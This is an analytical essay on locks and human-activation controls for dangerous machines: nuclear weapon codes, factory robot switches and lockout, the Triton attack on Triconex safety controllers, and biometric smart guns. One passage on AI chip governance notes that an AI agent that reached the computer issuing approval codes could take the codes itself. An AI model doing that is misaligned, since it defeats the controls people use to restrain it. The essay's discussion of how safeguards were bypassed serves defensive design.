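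In the 1950s, US policy tended to put being able to use nuclear weapons ahead of preventing their unauthorised use. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use them against a major attack if they had no time or no way to reach him. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned in January 1961 that a subordinate who couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents withdrew these permissions, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). The report attributes the change partly to better warning systems and communications, which made commanders less likely to need permission in advance.

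Many officers resented the locks. Some military studies in 1961 concluded that guards were enough, and the services had the name changed from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link. Wiesner pointed out in his memo that the codes could be held at any level of command, even by the American officer looking after the weapon, which would leave it as ready to fire as before. This made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that a unit could have a lock on every weapon and very little extra control.

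The safety devices met resistance too. One version of the B61 bomb had a strong link, but the ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it in Europe could not send the unique signal in flight. The ground crew could have sent it before take-off, but the Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so the bombs stood on alert with one of their two safety devices disabled. Stevens objected that the crew should at least send the signal as late as possible.

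### Eight zeros

The best-known story about military resistance concerns the Minuteman missiles. Kennedy's order covered weapons in Europe, but his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, believed he had also put locks on the Minutemen. In January 2004 Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told McNamara that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the codes to zeros. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

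Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, writes that everyone on the crews knew the combination, and that the launch checklist required them to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled anything other than zero. He says Strategic Air Command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might delay an authorised one, and did not introduce real codes until 1977. Blair was in a position to know about some of this period. The National Park Service confirms that he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and commanded Minuteman missiles from an underground bunker.

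The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The military answered that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports. It also described codes that are not stored in the launch control centres, according to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020). Maggelet calls the story ridiculous and notes that the panel has six code wheels, not eight.

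Blair (2015) responded by citing Air Force manuals. The 1973 edition shows a panel with eight wheels and gives 00000000 as their normal setting, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a code. The 1978 edition adds that step and gives the normal setting as a pair of characters repeated six times, so Maggelet may be remembering the newer panel. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the control centres and install panels that would need a code sent with the launch order.

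These documents aren't conclusive, because "normal" could mean the peacetime setting and the passage from the official history doesn't give the old code. But if the code was in the control centre, its digits hardly mattered, because the crew could use it without hearing from anyone. The official history supports Blair on this point, and the Air Force's denial doesn't address it.

Setting the code to zeros did not allow one person to start a war. Crews still needed keys and a verified order, as HuffPost notes, and officers in a second control centre had to take part. But the crews carried out these procedures themselves, so the code was the only part of the system that could have stopped them from outside.

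Strategic Air Command finally began using real codes to save money. It wanted fewer launch officers, who would have to go on duty more often, and proposed letting one member of each crew sleep during a shift. That would break the two-person rule, so the command needed a lock that the officer who was awake couldn't open. Blair says that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years.

### A bicycle-lock key

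Britain did not use the lock. *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (Schneier, 2007) quotes a description of how Royal Air Force crews armed their nuclear bombs until 1998 by turning a bicycle-lock key in a switch, with no code and no second key. A copy of the key would also have worked, so the bomb's security depended on the people around it. Senior officers reportedly argued that they could be trusted to obey orders, but the source is an anonymous forum post by Si, in *British Nukes armed with Cycle lock*.

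British submarines could also launch their missiles without any central control, according to a 2007 BBC report relayed by WSWS (2007). Knight-Boyle notes that American submarine crews were technically able to launch without outside help until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded device, 35 years after Kennedy's order.

No British officer ever misused one of the bombs, probably more because of the guards and the officers themselves than because of the key. Fleet owners who leave robots in car parks can't rely on similar guards or officers.

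### Locks for robots

The United States has fewer than 4,000 nuclear weapons and can afford armed guards, vetted crews and a team of engineers who test the locks by trying to break them. But there are millions of robots, each worth far less than a warhead, and their owners may keep them where any passer-by can reach them.

That makes some features of the nuclear locks a bad fit. If a delivery robot disabled itself permanently after a few wrong codes, a vandal could easily ruin many of them in an afternoon. A forced delay after each wrong code would be more sensible. The two-person rule would double the work of starting a fleet, and tired workers would soon share their codes.

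The bigger difference is how often people need to open the lock. A nuclear weapon may stay locked for decades and never receive an order to fire, and everyone would notice if an order came. A delivery robot is unlocked for most of its day. Permissive action links are therefore evidence that engineers can keep an unused machine locked, but little evidence that they can protect one in use. The links suit armed drones in storage better than delivery robots, because armed forces already guard the drones and seldom need them all at once.

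Some lessons from nuclear weapons apply to robots. A code should be kept where the machine's operators and software can't reach it until they need it, and an inspector should check this, because a lock with a code of all zeros looks like a working lock. Robot makers often ship products with a standard password, which has the same fault. A lock is also much easier to design into a machine than to add later. The F-4 could not send the signal that its bomb required, and a ten-year-old robot may have no room for a switch in its power path. A robot could also have a weak link, such as a part in the motor circuit that breaks if someone forces open the lock's box.

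*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, cites permissive action links as a precedent for AI chips that would need cryptographic approval from several parties before a risky use. Large data centres are more like missile silos than delivery robots are, because there are fewer of them and their owners already guard them. But an approval system has to keep its keys away from the AI it is meant to restrain. If an AI agent can reach the computer that issues the codes, it can get the codes itself, as Minuteman crews could before 1977.

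## Industrial robots: enabling switches, keys and lockout

Factory robots have keys, padlocks and hand-held switches that let a person decide whether the machine may move. Engineers designed these controls to protect workers from accidents, with little thought of hijackers. Factory workers use them all the time, often while a production line stands idle. Their experience is probably better evidence than that of nuclear crews, who almost never unlock a weapon for actual use, of how people treat a human-activation control once it has become a routine nuisance.

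### A technician enters a robot cell

An industrial robot usually works in a *cell*, an area with a fence or with sensors that stop the robot when someone enters. In automatic mode the robot repeats its program at full speed, and OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, expects employers to keep people out of its reach. Swedish and Japanese studies cited by OSHA found that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing and maintenance, which can require someone to enter the cell.

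Suppose a robot that stacks boxes has started dropping them, and a technician needs to correct the position of its gripper. She stops the robot and turns a key on the mode selector from automatic to manual. Staff must be able to lock the selector in each position, for example with a removable key, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary of the international safety standard for industrial robots. If she takes the key with her, nobody else can easily switch the robot back to automatic while she is inside its work area. The standard also allows an access code instead of a key. A code is harder to lose, but she can't take it away from a colleague who knows it or a hijacker who has learned it. However, people can leave a key in the wrong position, as happened with a safety controller at a petrochemical plant.

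When she opens the gate, an *interlock* stops automatic operation. An interlock is a device that prevents a machine from running unless a safety condition is met. She carries the *teach pendant*, a portable unit for moving and programming the robot, into the cell. One robot manual, *Safety, Operation Panel, Teach Pendant*, requires programmers to do this so that nobody else can take control without their knowledge. The manual also warns that external signals can change the robot's movements without notice.

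In manual mode the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. If it moves towards the technician and she takes half a second to react, it travels 12.5 centimetres in that time, plus its braking distance. At two metres per second it would travel one metre in that time.

The robot moves only while the operator holds an *enabling switch* on the pendant in its middle position. *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a guide from the manufacturer IDEC, explains that the switch is off when nobody touches it, on when the operator presses it lightly, and off again when she squeezes it hard. Nobody can predict whether a startled person will let go or grip tighter, so the switch is designed to stop the robot in both cases. After a hard squeeze, it stays off while her grip relaxes, so that the robot doesn't restart as the switch passes back through the middle position.

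Under a standard from IEC (2020), the international body for electrical standards, pressing the enabling switch allows a separate start control to work but doesn't itself move the robot, and letting go both stops the machine and prevents a new start. The robot is therefore armed only while somebody's hand keeps pressing the switch. This design assumes that a robot is safe once it stops, which is true of an arm with good brakes but not of a humanoid that has to balance.

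When the technician has finished, she leaves the cell, closes the gate and resets the safety system from outside. She then turns the key back to automatic and presses start. Closing the gate must not be enough to restart the robot, because a colleague could close it while she was still inside. Before pressing reset, she is supposed to look to make sure the cell is empty.

### Padlocks on the power supply

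For repairs that don't require the robot to move, workers use *lockout*. They switch off the energy supply, and each worker puts a personal padlock on the switch, which can't be turned back on until everyone has removed their padlock. The workers also have to release any stored energy, since a spring, a capacitor or a pressurised cylinder can move an arm after the power is off. Then they try to start the robot to check that it has no power.

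OSHA describes an accident in which a worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally turned on the power switch, and the robot's arm struck the worker's hand. A padlock on the switch would have prevented this, but OSHA also faults the robot's design, because turning on the power should not have made it move without a separate arming step.

Lockout is the strongest of these controls against a hijacker, because it disconnects the robot from its power. Padlocks are also a cheap way to solve part of the identity problem, since only the worker who put a padlock on should have the key. But workers remove the padlocks when the repair ends, so lockout doesn't protect the robot during normal operation.

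Even during repairs, lockout is often impractical for part of the job, because a technician can't watch a fault occur in a machine that is off. An interviewee in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* estimates that about 95% of repairs after a breakdown need the power on at some point. While the power is on, the technician depends on the enabling switch and the speed limit, which protect her only if the robot's control system responds to the switch and enforces the limit.

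### New rules on cybersecurity

The main international standard for these controls is ISO 10218. The part on robots, from ISO (2025), covers operating modes, the enabling function, protection from unexpected start-up and an interlock on starting and restarting. It also covers a *single point of control*, meaning only one control station can direct the robot at a time, which should block remote commands while a technician is using the pendant. A second part, also from ISO (2025), covers the complete cell, including unexpected restarts and remote interventions.

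Both parts now include requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. A member of the committee that wrote the standard says in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that anyone following the standard must now carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment. The member would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443, the main set of standards for securing industrial control systems. The committee is writing further guidance.

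The new edition also adds rules for safety signals sent over a network. Designers usually assume that the network is unreliable and have the devices at each end check for lost or garbled messages. These checks work well against electrical noise but less well against a hijacker who can compose a valid message, unless the devices also check who sent it.

The 2011 edition required, by default, that safety functions be duplicated enough to survive a single fault. According to the committee member, the 2025 edition drops that requirement, and the committee settled on a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous running. That limit is useful for parts that wear out at random, but it doesn't measure security against a hijacker, who can cause a failure on the first day and repeat it on every robot of the same model. Duplication wouldn't necessarily help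 either, because an attack that defeats one channel may also defeat an identical second one.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is a law, and it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. IBF Solutions reports that two of its cybersecurity provisions worry manufacturers, one on protection against corruption (changes to a machine's software or data) and one on the safety and reliability of control systems. A detailed standard on protection against corruption was still unfinished when manufacturers began asking for more time.

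CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asks the European Commission to postpone these provisions until 11 December 2027, when similar duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act take effect. It argues that small companies need time to find experts and that companies can't manage two rounds of compliance work. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept the January starting date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the changes and mentions no delay for cybersecurity.

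The July amendment requires the Commission to write the EU's requirements for high-risk AI into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These requirements will apply to AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people near a robot. Such a system does part of the job that a fence or gate switch used to do.

### How often workers bypass the controls

In 2003 Germany's accident insurers began a study of disabled safety devices because their inspectors kept reporting serious accidents on machines that someone had tampered with. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used two questionnaires. In the first, 940 people estimated how common tampering was. About 65% of them were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other people on training courses. The second recorded 202 actual cases, which inspectors had found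 on routine visits or heard about from staff. Most of the cases came from small and medium-sized metalworking firms.

In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), the 940 respondents estimated on average that 37% of protective devices were out of action at least some of the time, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The 37% is an average of opinions, although people often quote it as a count of devices. Companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third. The 202 cases can't show how common disabled devices are, because inspectors filled in that questionnaire only after finding one.

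The cases better explain how tampering happens. The full report, available from the insurers' umbrella organisation DGUV, mainly describes machining centres, presses, milling machines and lathes, so its findings apply to robots only by analogy. Most of the machines were fairly new. Disabling a device took 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody needed to make or buy a special tool or key. In ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the means to do it with the machine. Management tolerated the tampering in almost 60% of cases.

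Workers often wanted to save time. In the larger survey, 43% of the reasons people gave concerned faster work, time pressure or higher output. About a quarter of the operators of the 202 machines mentioned speed and productivity. Others wanted a better view of the tool, and just over 9% said they couldn't do the work any other way. They may well have been right, because for roughly 30% to 40% of the machines on which workers had disabled a protective device to run the machine automatically or set it up, there was no safe way to do that task. In Britain, the HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* also found tampering when workers set up machines, tested programs and cleared away metal chips.

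On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the added danger of tampering at 2.53 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.23. Workers who have often done something without injury tend to conclude that it is harmless. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents, though tampering didn't necessarily cause all of them.

### Has practice improved?

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, from 2020 to 2022. They estimated that workers had disabled safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% on which the safeguards were permanently disabled. Of those surveyed, 57.3% thought the practice had become less common over the previous ten years, and 18.5% thought it had become more common.

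The 37% and 27% figures can't be compared directly, because the first survey covered protective devices in metalworking and the second covered machines in many industries. In woodworking and metalworking, the newer estimate was 39.6% of machines. A machine counts as tampered with if workers have disabled just one of its safeguards, so the share of machines will normally be higher than the share of devices. Practice has therefore probably improved, though nobody can work out from these surveys by how much. Tampering still causes an estimated 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, according to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022).

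Managers seem to have a large influence on tampering. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected where managers tolerated it, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Just over half of all respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the tampering. Estimates were also higher for companies with fewer than 50 employees (37.1%) than for large ones (23.1%). A law requiring human activation of robots would therefore probably work worst in small businesses, which are also the hardest for inspectors to cover.

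These workers were disabling devices that protected their own hands. A start-up control against hijacking would mostly protect other people, from an attack that the worker has probably never seen, so workers would probably be at least as willing to disable it. If they permanently disabled the control on 10% of a fleet of 10,000 delivery robots, a hijacker could start 1,000 robots without anyone's help, and the fleet's owner might not know which ones.

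European rules already require manufacturers to make safeguards hard to defeat, but the standard that the 2006 study cites defines a safeguard as easy to defeat if a person can do it by hand or with a readily available object. That test is sensible for a worker in a hurry but too weak for a determined attacker, especially one with access to the machine and plenty of time.

Designers can make tampering less tempting by giving workers a permitted way to do the job. An enabling switch, for example, lets a technician work beside a moving robot without disabling the gate interlock. A delivery robot would need something similar, perhaps a slow test mode, or technicians will bypass the start control. In the newer German survey, 72.4% of respondents favoured "intelligent" safeguards, which include control systems that detect tampering. A robot could, for instance, report a start switch that hasn't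 opened for a week, since it is probably broken or bypassed. The report would have to come from a part of the robot that a hijacker can't reprogram.

### Nobody holds a switch in automatic mode

The enabling switch depends on having a person beside the robot, but factories buy robots mainly so that nobody has to be there. A machine shop may load its robots with metal in the evening, start them and send everyone home. People call this *lights-out* manufacturing because the machines can run unattended in the dark. IDEC points out that even highly automated plants need people for start-up, changeovers and teaching the robots new tasks. A person still has to start the robots, but one button press may cover a whole night's work, and it gives no protection once they are running.

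The controls also assume a cooperative worker. The technician wants the robot to stop when it does something unexpected, and her only reason to tape down her switch would be to save effort. If a hijacker has altered the robot's program while she was adjusting the gripper, she will check that the cell is empty and start the altered program herself, just as the depot worker sent out the robot with the false address.

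A fence does more than any switch to limit the harm from a hijacked industrial robot in automatic mode. The robot can wreck its tools or throw what it is holding, but it can't leave the fenced area. ISO 10218 is written for workplaces where the public is excluded and the operators are working adults. A delivery robot on a pavement has no fence, and the people around it are untrained and don't know where its stop button is.

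Some factories have removed the fence too. In a *collaborative* application, robots and workers share a space, and the robot slows down as people approach or limits the force with which it can hit them. According to OSHA, a manufacturer can limit force by building a small robot that is too weak to hurt anyone much, or by restricting a stronger one with sensors and control logic. The stronger robot is safe only while its sensors and logic work as intended. Since a hijacker can't make a weak robot strong, this is a reason to follow RAND's advice and leave out power that the job doesn't need.

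*Ready or not, robots are here* (David, 2025) reports that Damith Herath of the University of Canberra and colleagues found they could compromise a widely used collaborative robot arm by plugging in a USB stick with malicious code on it. Herath warns that an attacker could then take full control and cause severe injuries. The article's sponsor, a cybersecurity company, sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in alarming readers, but the weakness is plausible. A purely remote hijacker couldn't carry out the attack because it needs somebody at the robot, but that person could be an employee who plugs in an infected stick without knowing what is on it.

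Companies can look for altered safety settings by comparing *checksums*, short numbers that a computer calculates from the settings and that change when the settings do. OSHA recommends this as a quick check between inspections. It will catch a technician's careless change or an unrecorded adjustment. But a hijacker who controls the computer that calculates the checksum can make it show the old number, so an inspector would need to read the settings with a separate device.

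One kind of collaborative robot does require a worker to keep pressing a switch in automatic mode. With *hand-guided control*, the worker steers the robot, for example to place a heavy box on a truck, and the robot moves only while the worker holds the switch down. This protects against hijacking much better than a start button, because a person is present for every movement and can stop it by letting go. It also takes one worker per robot. That is reasonable when a task needs the robot's strength and the worker's judgement, but it defeats the purpose of a robot meant to work alone.

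Sensors already control the restart on some robots. Under the rules that OSHA describes, a collaborative robot may stop when a worker enters its space, keep its motors powered, and resume by itself once the sensors confirm that everyone has left. OSHA reports an accident in which a worker cleaned a dirty sensor on a robot that was still in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. With better sensors, automatic restart could still be safer than relying on a tired person to look around the cell before pressing reset. But to protect against hijacking, a person would still have to decide whether the robot should run the program now loaded in it, because no sensor in the cell can detect whether the company's staff want that.

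## The Triconex safety controller: a physical key left in the wrong position

In 2017, intruders loaded a malicious program into the emergency shutdown equipment of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The equipment had a key switch that blocked reprogramming unless someone turned the key in person. The intruders were working over a network and couldn't turn it, but the plant's staff had left it in the position that allows reprogramming. Few physical controls of this kind have faced a skilled attacker, so the case is unusually good evidence of what such a control can do.

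### What the controller and its key do

The Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast makes fuels and plastics. One set of computers, the control system, runs its valves, pumps and burners from minute to minute. Separate computers called *safety controllers* shut the process down if they detect dangerous conditions, without waiting for a person to agree. E&E News, which investigated the attack, compares them to a household circuit breaker.

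Petro Rabigh used Triconex safety controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. Some of them protected the burners and the sulphur recovery unit, where an accident could release hydrogen sulphide, an explosive gas that can kill almost instantly. If a hijacker took over only the control system and created a dangerous condition, the safety controllers would probably stop the plant before anyone was hurt. A hijacker who took over the safety controllers as well could keep the plant running until something exploded.

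Engineers sometimes change a safety controller's program over the network, from a computer called an engineering workstation. The position of a key on the controller determines whether it accepts the change. The controller should reject changes when the key is set to RUN, and it accepts them when the key is set to PROGRAM. The key has nothing to do with starting the plant.

### Two shutdowns

Robert Lee of the security firm Dragos, quoted in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), said the intruders had been in the company's network since 2014. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) says only that they were there by May 2017. A badly configured firewall let them cross from the office network to the plant's, and by 29 May they had reached an engineering workstation for the safety controllers.

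On 2 June the intruders put an early version of their program on one controller. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut down the refinery, which they almost certainly didn't want. The refinery stayed shut for a week.

Accounts differ on why nobody found them then. Julian Gutmanis, who later investigated the attack, told a conference that Schneider had mistaken it for a mechanical failure and overlooked several warning signs. Schneider replied that the plant had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Cutting their power had cleared their memory, so Schneider found nothing wrong and sent them back. Schneider may have been right about the processors, but the logins could still have been found on the workstation.

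The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, during the Saudi weekend, and involved six controllers. This time the investigators found that someone had been operating the workstation remotely. The investigators copied the malicious files shortly before the intruders deleted them. The malware became known as *Triton* or *Trisis*, and US government reports call it HatMan. The shutdown lasted ten days and cost the company about $938,000 in revenue.

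The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in Triton. Each controller has several processors that check one another, and when their code no longer matched, the controllers put the plant into a safe state. So Petro Rabigh avoided an accident because its controllers fail safe and the attackers made mistakes. More careful attackers might have stayed hidden until they were ready to cause an accident.

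In October 2018 the security firm FireEye linked the attack to a state research institute in Moscow. Two years later the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2020), blocked the institute's property under US jurisdiction. A US grand jury indicted one of the institute's programmers, Evgeny Gladkikh, in June 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The indictment, unsealed in March 2022, also alleges that the group tried and failed in 2018 to break into a US company that owned similar refineries. No court has tried the charges, and the State Department has offered up to $10 million for information.

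### Why the key was in PROGRAM

According to one sentence in Idaho National Laboratory's study, the intruders put the key in PROGRAM on 4 August. This is probably a mistake, because nobody has reported an accomplice inside the plant and E&E News writes that the intruders could overwrite only the devices that staff had left in PROGRAM.

At least one key was presumably also in PROGRAM on 2 June, since Triton couldn't have loaded otherwise. If so, a week-long shutdown did not prompt anyone to check the keys.

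The key may have been left in the wrong position because the controllers were ten minutes' walk from the control room, according to the podcast Darknet Diaries, which interviewed Gutmanis and a colleague. An engineer working alone and following the rules would walk out to turn the key, back to make the change, out again to return the key to RUN, and back once more. That is 40 minutes of walking for a change that might take five. The podcast's host guesses that staff were lazy or forgot, but no member of staff has given a public account.

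Like the metalworkers who disable machine guards, the engineers could save time by leaving the key in PROGRAM without seeing any harm. A controller in PROGRAM still shuts the plant down in an emergency, so the wrong position makes no difference unless there is an attacker. But leaving the key there removes the human step as completely as a motor that turned it on command would. Owners can bypass any human activation step this way if a person can perform it once and never undo it.

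The plant had an alarm for this. Operators saw messages that controllers were in PROGRAM, but the procedures required them to acknowledge these only once a day, so they dismissed them. People soon get used to an alarm that appears every day. It would have been more useful if it had sounded only when a key was in PROGRAM and no engineer had an approved job on that controller, as was the case on the night of 4 August. It could also have gone to a manager after a few hours, though managers can get used to alarms too.

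### What the key would have stopped

Schneider says that with the key in the correct position, "the injection of malware would not have been successful" (quoted in Dark Reading, *Schneider Electric Offers Additional Details on Triton Malware*). Schneider had an interest in drawing attention to the customer's mistake, because Triton also exploited a flaw in the controller that Schneider hadn't known about. But *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, supports the company's claim. It found that Triton checked the key's position before trying to load itself and stopped if the key wasn't in PROGRAM.

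This shows that the key would have stopped Triton as written. Its makers might have written it differently if they had found every key in RUN. They were skilled enough to find one unknown flaw and might have found another, perhaps one that didn't depend on the key.

The intruders could also have waited for engineers to turn the key to PROGRAM, which they must do whenever they make a legitimate change. The intruders had already spent months or years in the network and could probably have spent a few more. Automation World's *Triton Gone Wild* lists Schneider's conditions for a successful attack, which include somebody leaving the key in PROGRAM for long enough. If engineers open a controller for an hour twice a year, an intruder has two hours a year to act, with an engineer working on the controller each time. This is much safer than leaving the key in PROGRAM all year.

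Even a carefully kept key leaves a gap. The intruders controlled the workstation engineers use to send changes, so they could have tried to hide something in a change that an engineer meant to make. The engineer would then have unknowingly turned the key for them.

### After the program was inside

CISA found that once Triton was running, it obeyed commands from any device on the safety network "regardless of key switch position", including RUN. An engineer who noticed the mistake and turned the key back would have stopped the alarm but left the intruders in control. The plant's staff would then have trusted the controller more than before, even though it was still compromised.

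Triton altered only the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory, so a full restart would have removed the change. But safety controllers often run for more than ten years without one, according to Darknet Diaries. A restart also destroys the evidence, as happened with the processors sent to California.

CISA doesn't describe how the key is wired, but its findings strongly suggest that software enforces the key's setting. Triton could rewrite the working copy of the firmware while the key was in RUN, which would have been impossible if the key had cut a circuit needed for writing to that memory. The key therefore appears to work like a start button that only sends a signal to a robot's computer, and an attacker who has replaced part of the firmware can override the key.

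The weakness may be common. Chemical Facility Security News (2018), a blog on chemical plant security, points out that many industrial controllers have similar switches, though it was unclear whether Triton's methods would work on them.

Putting the key in the circuit would help only partly, because the key cannot block writes to working memory, which a computer needs constantly to run. A designer can instead protect the permanent copy of the firmware by storing it on a chip that can be written to only when the key closes a circuit. Every restart with the key in RUN would then load a clean copy. This would suit a delivery robot better than a safety controller, since the robot can restart every morning. But an intruder who still had network access and knew of a flaw could infect the robot again the same day, so the owner would also have to fix the flaw.

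### Current advice and newer controllers

Schneider Electric's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities* (2020) tells customers to keep safety controllers on an isolated network and to display an alarm whenever a key is in PROGRAM. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that staff should remove the key and store it securely. The FBI recommends locked cabinets, regular audits of the keys and a formal procedure for changing their position.

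These measures are sensible, and forgetting to remove a key is harder than forgetting to turn it. But most of them require more diligence from people who already find the procedure tiresome, and Petro Rabigh had the recommended alarm in 2017. Isolating the network is more effective because it protects the controller even when somebody forgets the key. However, it also makes remote maintenance impossible, so plants are tempted to reconnect the network.

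In June 2018, Schneider released version 11.3 of the controller, which fixed the flaw that Triton had exploited. The FBI says later versions have further security improvements, but it warned in 2022 that older controllers were still in use.

The newer design keeps the key, which Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009 MP and TCM 4351B* (2021) calls a "write-protect keyswitch". The name alone doesn't show whether the key physically blocks writing. The notice describes two flaws that could make parts of the system reset, but only while the key is in PROGRAM. A plant that leaves its keys in that position therefore still exposes itself to attacks it could have avoided.

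Later controllers can also require a digital signature on a new program. CISA considers this a stopgap, because the signing certificates are on the engineering workstation. An intruder who controls the workstation, as these intruders did, could use them to sign a malicious program. The Minuteman launch codes had the same fault while they were kept in the control centres, with the crews they were meant to restrain.

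Requiring approval on a second device doesn't help if an attacker can choose the device, as Petro Rabigh found when it tried to expel the intruders. Its security team began requiring a code sent by text message for each login. According to E&E News, the intruders changed the phone numbers in the company's contact lists so that the codes went to them.

### A key on every robot

A robot maker could copy the good part of this design by fitting each robot with a key that must be turned before the robot accepts new software. If a fleet of 10,000 robots got one update a month, and turning each key and later turning it back took a minute in total, the job would take about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time position. That is far less work than starting every robot by hand each day. But the owner could save the salary by leaving all the keys in the update position, which would remove the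 protection.

The consequences could also spread further than they did in Saudi Arabia. Triton worked on one processor model with a narrow range of firmware versions, and causing an accident would have required detailed knowledge of that plant. Robots in a fleet are usually identical, so a program that works on one would work on every other whose key was in the wrong position.

Petro Rabigh had trained engineers, a daily alarm and a poisonous gas on site, yet its staff still left six keys in PROGRAM. A robot's owner is unlikely to do better with the same kind of key. A switch that springs back when released, like a factory robot's enabling switch, would not rely on anyone's memory, but someone would have to hold it for the whole update. A timer could instead lock the robot again after ten minutes, if it ran on a separate circuit that the robot's software could not reset. The technician would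 then need only one trip to each robot, and the robot would lock even if the technician forgot about it.

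## Smart guns: fingerprint and face recognition on a weapon

The Triconex key would have worked for anyone who turned it, but a *smart gun*, or personalised gun, should fire only for its owner and people the owner has approved. Engineers have worked on the idea for about thirty years, longer than on an identity check for any other dangerous consumer product. *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), an annual report by the Maryland Handgun Roster Board, lists a 1995 study of the requirements by Sandia, the laboratory that developed locks for American nuclear weapons. Companies have tried to sell such guns since at least 1997, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024), but the guns remain rare.

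### How the Biofire pistol works

The best-known model is a 9mm pistol from Biofire, a Colorado start-up, which sells it for $1,499, mainly for home defence. It has a fingerprint sensor on the grip, where the middle finger rests, and an infrared face sensor at the back. *Are You Going to Buy Biofire's Smart Gun?* (Sim, 2025) describes firing it at a trade show. Picking the gun up starts both sensors, and when either one recognises a registered user, a white light turns green and the gun can fire. Biofire told the website The Truth About Guns that this takes less than a second.

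Either a fingerprint or a face match unlocks the gun, so an owner wearing gloves can use their face and an owner wearing a mask can use a finger. After that, the gun does not check identity again. Sensors in the grip detect only that a hand is still holding it, according to SHOT Business' *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023). Sim reports that the gun locks in less than 200 milliseconds when the hand lets go.

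The grip sensors work much like the enabling switch on a factory robot's pendant, since permission lasts only while somebody's hand stays in place. This works well for a gun, but nobody holds a delivery robot while it works, so its permission would have to end some other way, such as by expiring after each trip and requiring a new check before the next.

Owners register users through a docking station that connects to the gun by cable. The gun accepts up to five people, and adding or removing one requires the owner's finger or face. Biofire says the pistol has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS and that the biometric records never leave it, so a remote hijacker has no obvious way in. A delivery robot can't be isolated as completely because it has to receive orders. Its fingerprint reader could be isolated, though, if the reader's only connection were a wire to the motor switch.

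An identity check does not prevent harm by someone who is authorised to use the device. WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition is now* quotes a campaigner who said that children in the United States unintentionally shot someone more than 320 times in 2022, killing 145 people. A smart gun could prevent many such shootings. But more than half of American gun deaths are suicides, and a smart gun would still fire for a suicidal owner. Biofire's founder, Kai Kloepfer, also concedes that his pistol would not have stopped the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, that prompted him to develop it. Similarly, a fingerprint check on a robot would not stop an authorised worker from starting it without knowing that a hijacker has changed its destination. To prevent that, the fingerprint would have to approve one particular request that the worker has read on a separate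 device.

### When a sensor or the battery fails

If one of Biofire's sensors breaks, the other can still unlock the gun. If both fail, or the owner is wearing gloves and a mask, the gun stays locked. A flat battery should also keep it locked, because the trigger is electronic. Pulling it sends a signal to a circuit, which fires the gun. Biofire calls this "fire-by-wire" (Luke C., 2026, *Biofire's Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun*). Sim says the battery lasts a week in normal conditions, while Biofire says it lasts for months.

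Massachusetts approved the pistol for sale in March 2025. GOAL, a gun owners' group in the state, says officials had not answered its questions about what would happen when the battery ran out and how a laboratory had tested a gun that fires only for registered users.

A prototype of the gun also twice failed to fire at a demonstration for the news agency Reuters in April 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric ‘Smart Gun’ reaches pre-orders*. Kloepfer blamed mechanical parts made for the prototype and said the electronics had passed their tests, The Star's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US* (2023) reports. He may well be right, but people who buy a gun for emergencies are unlikely to care which part failed.

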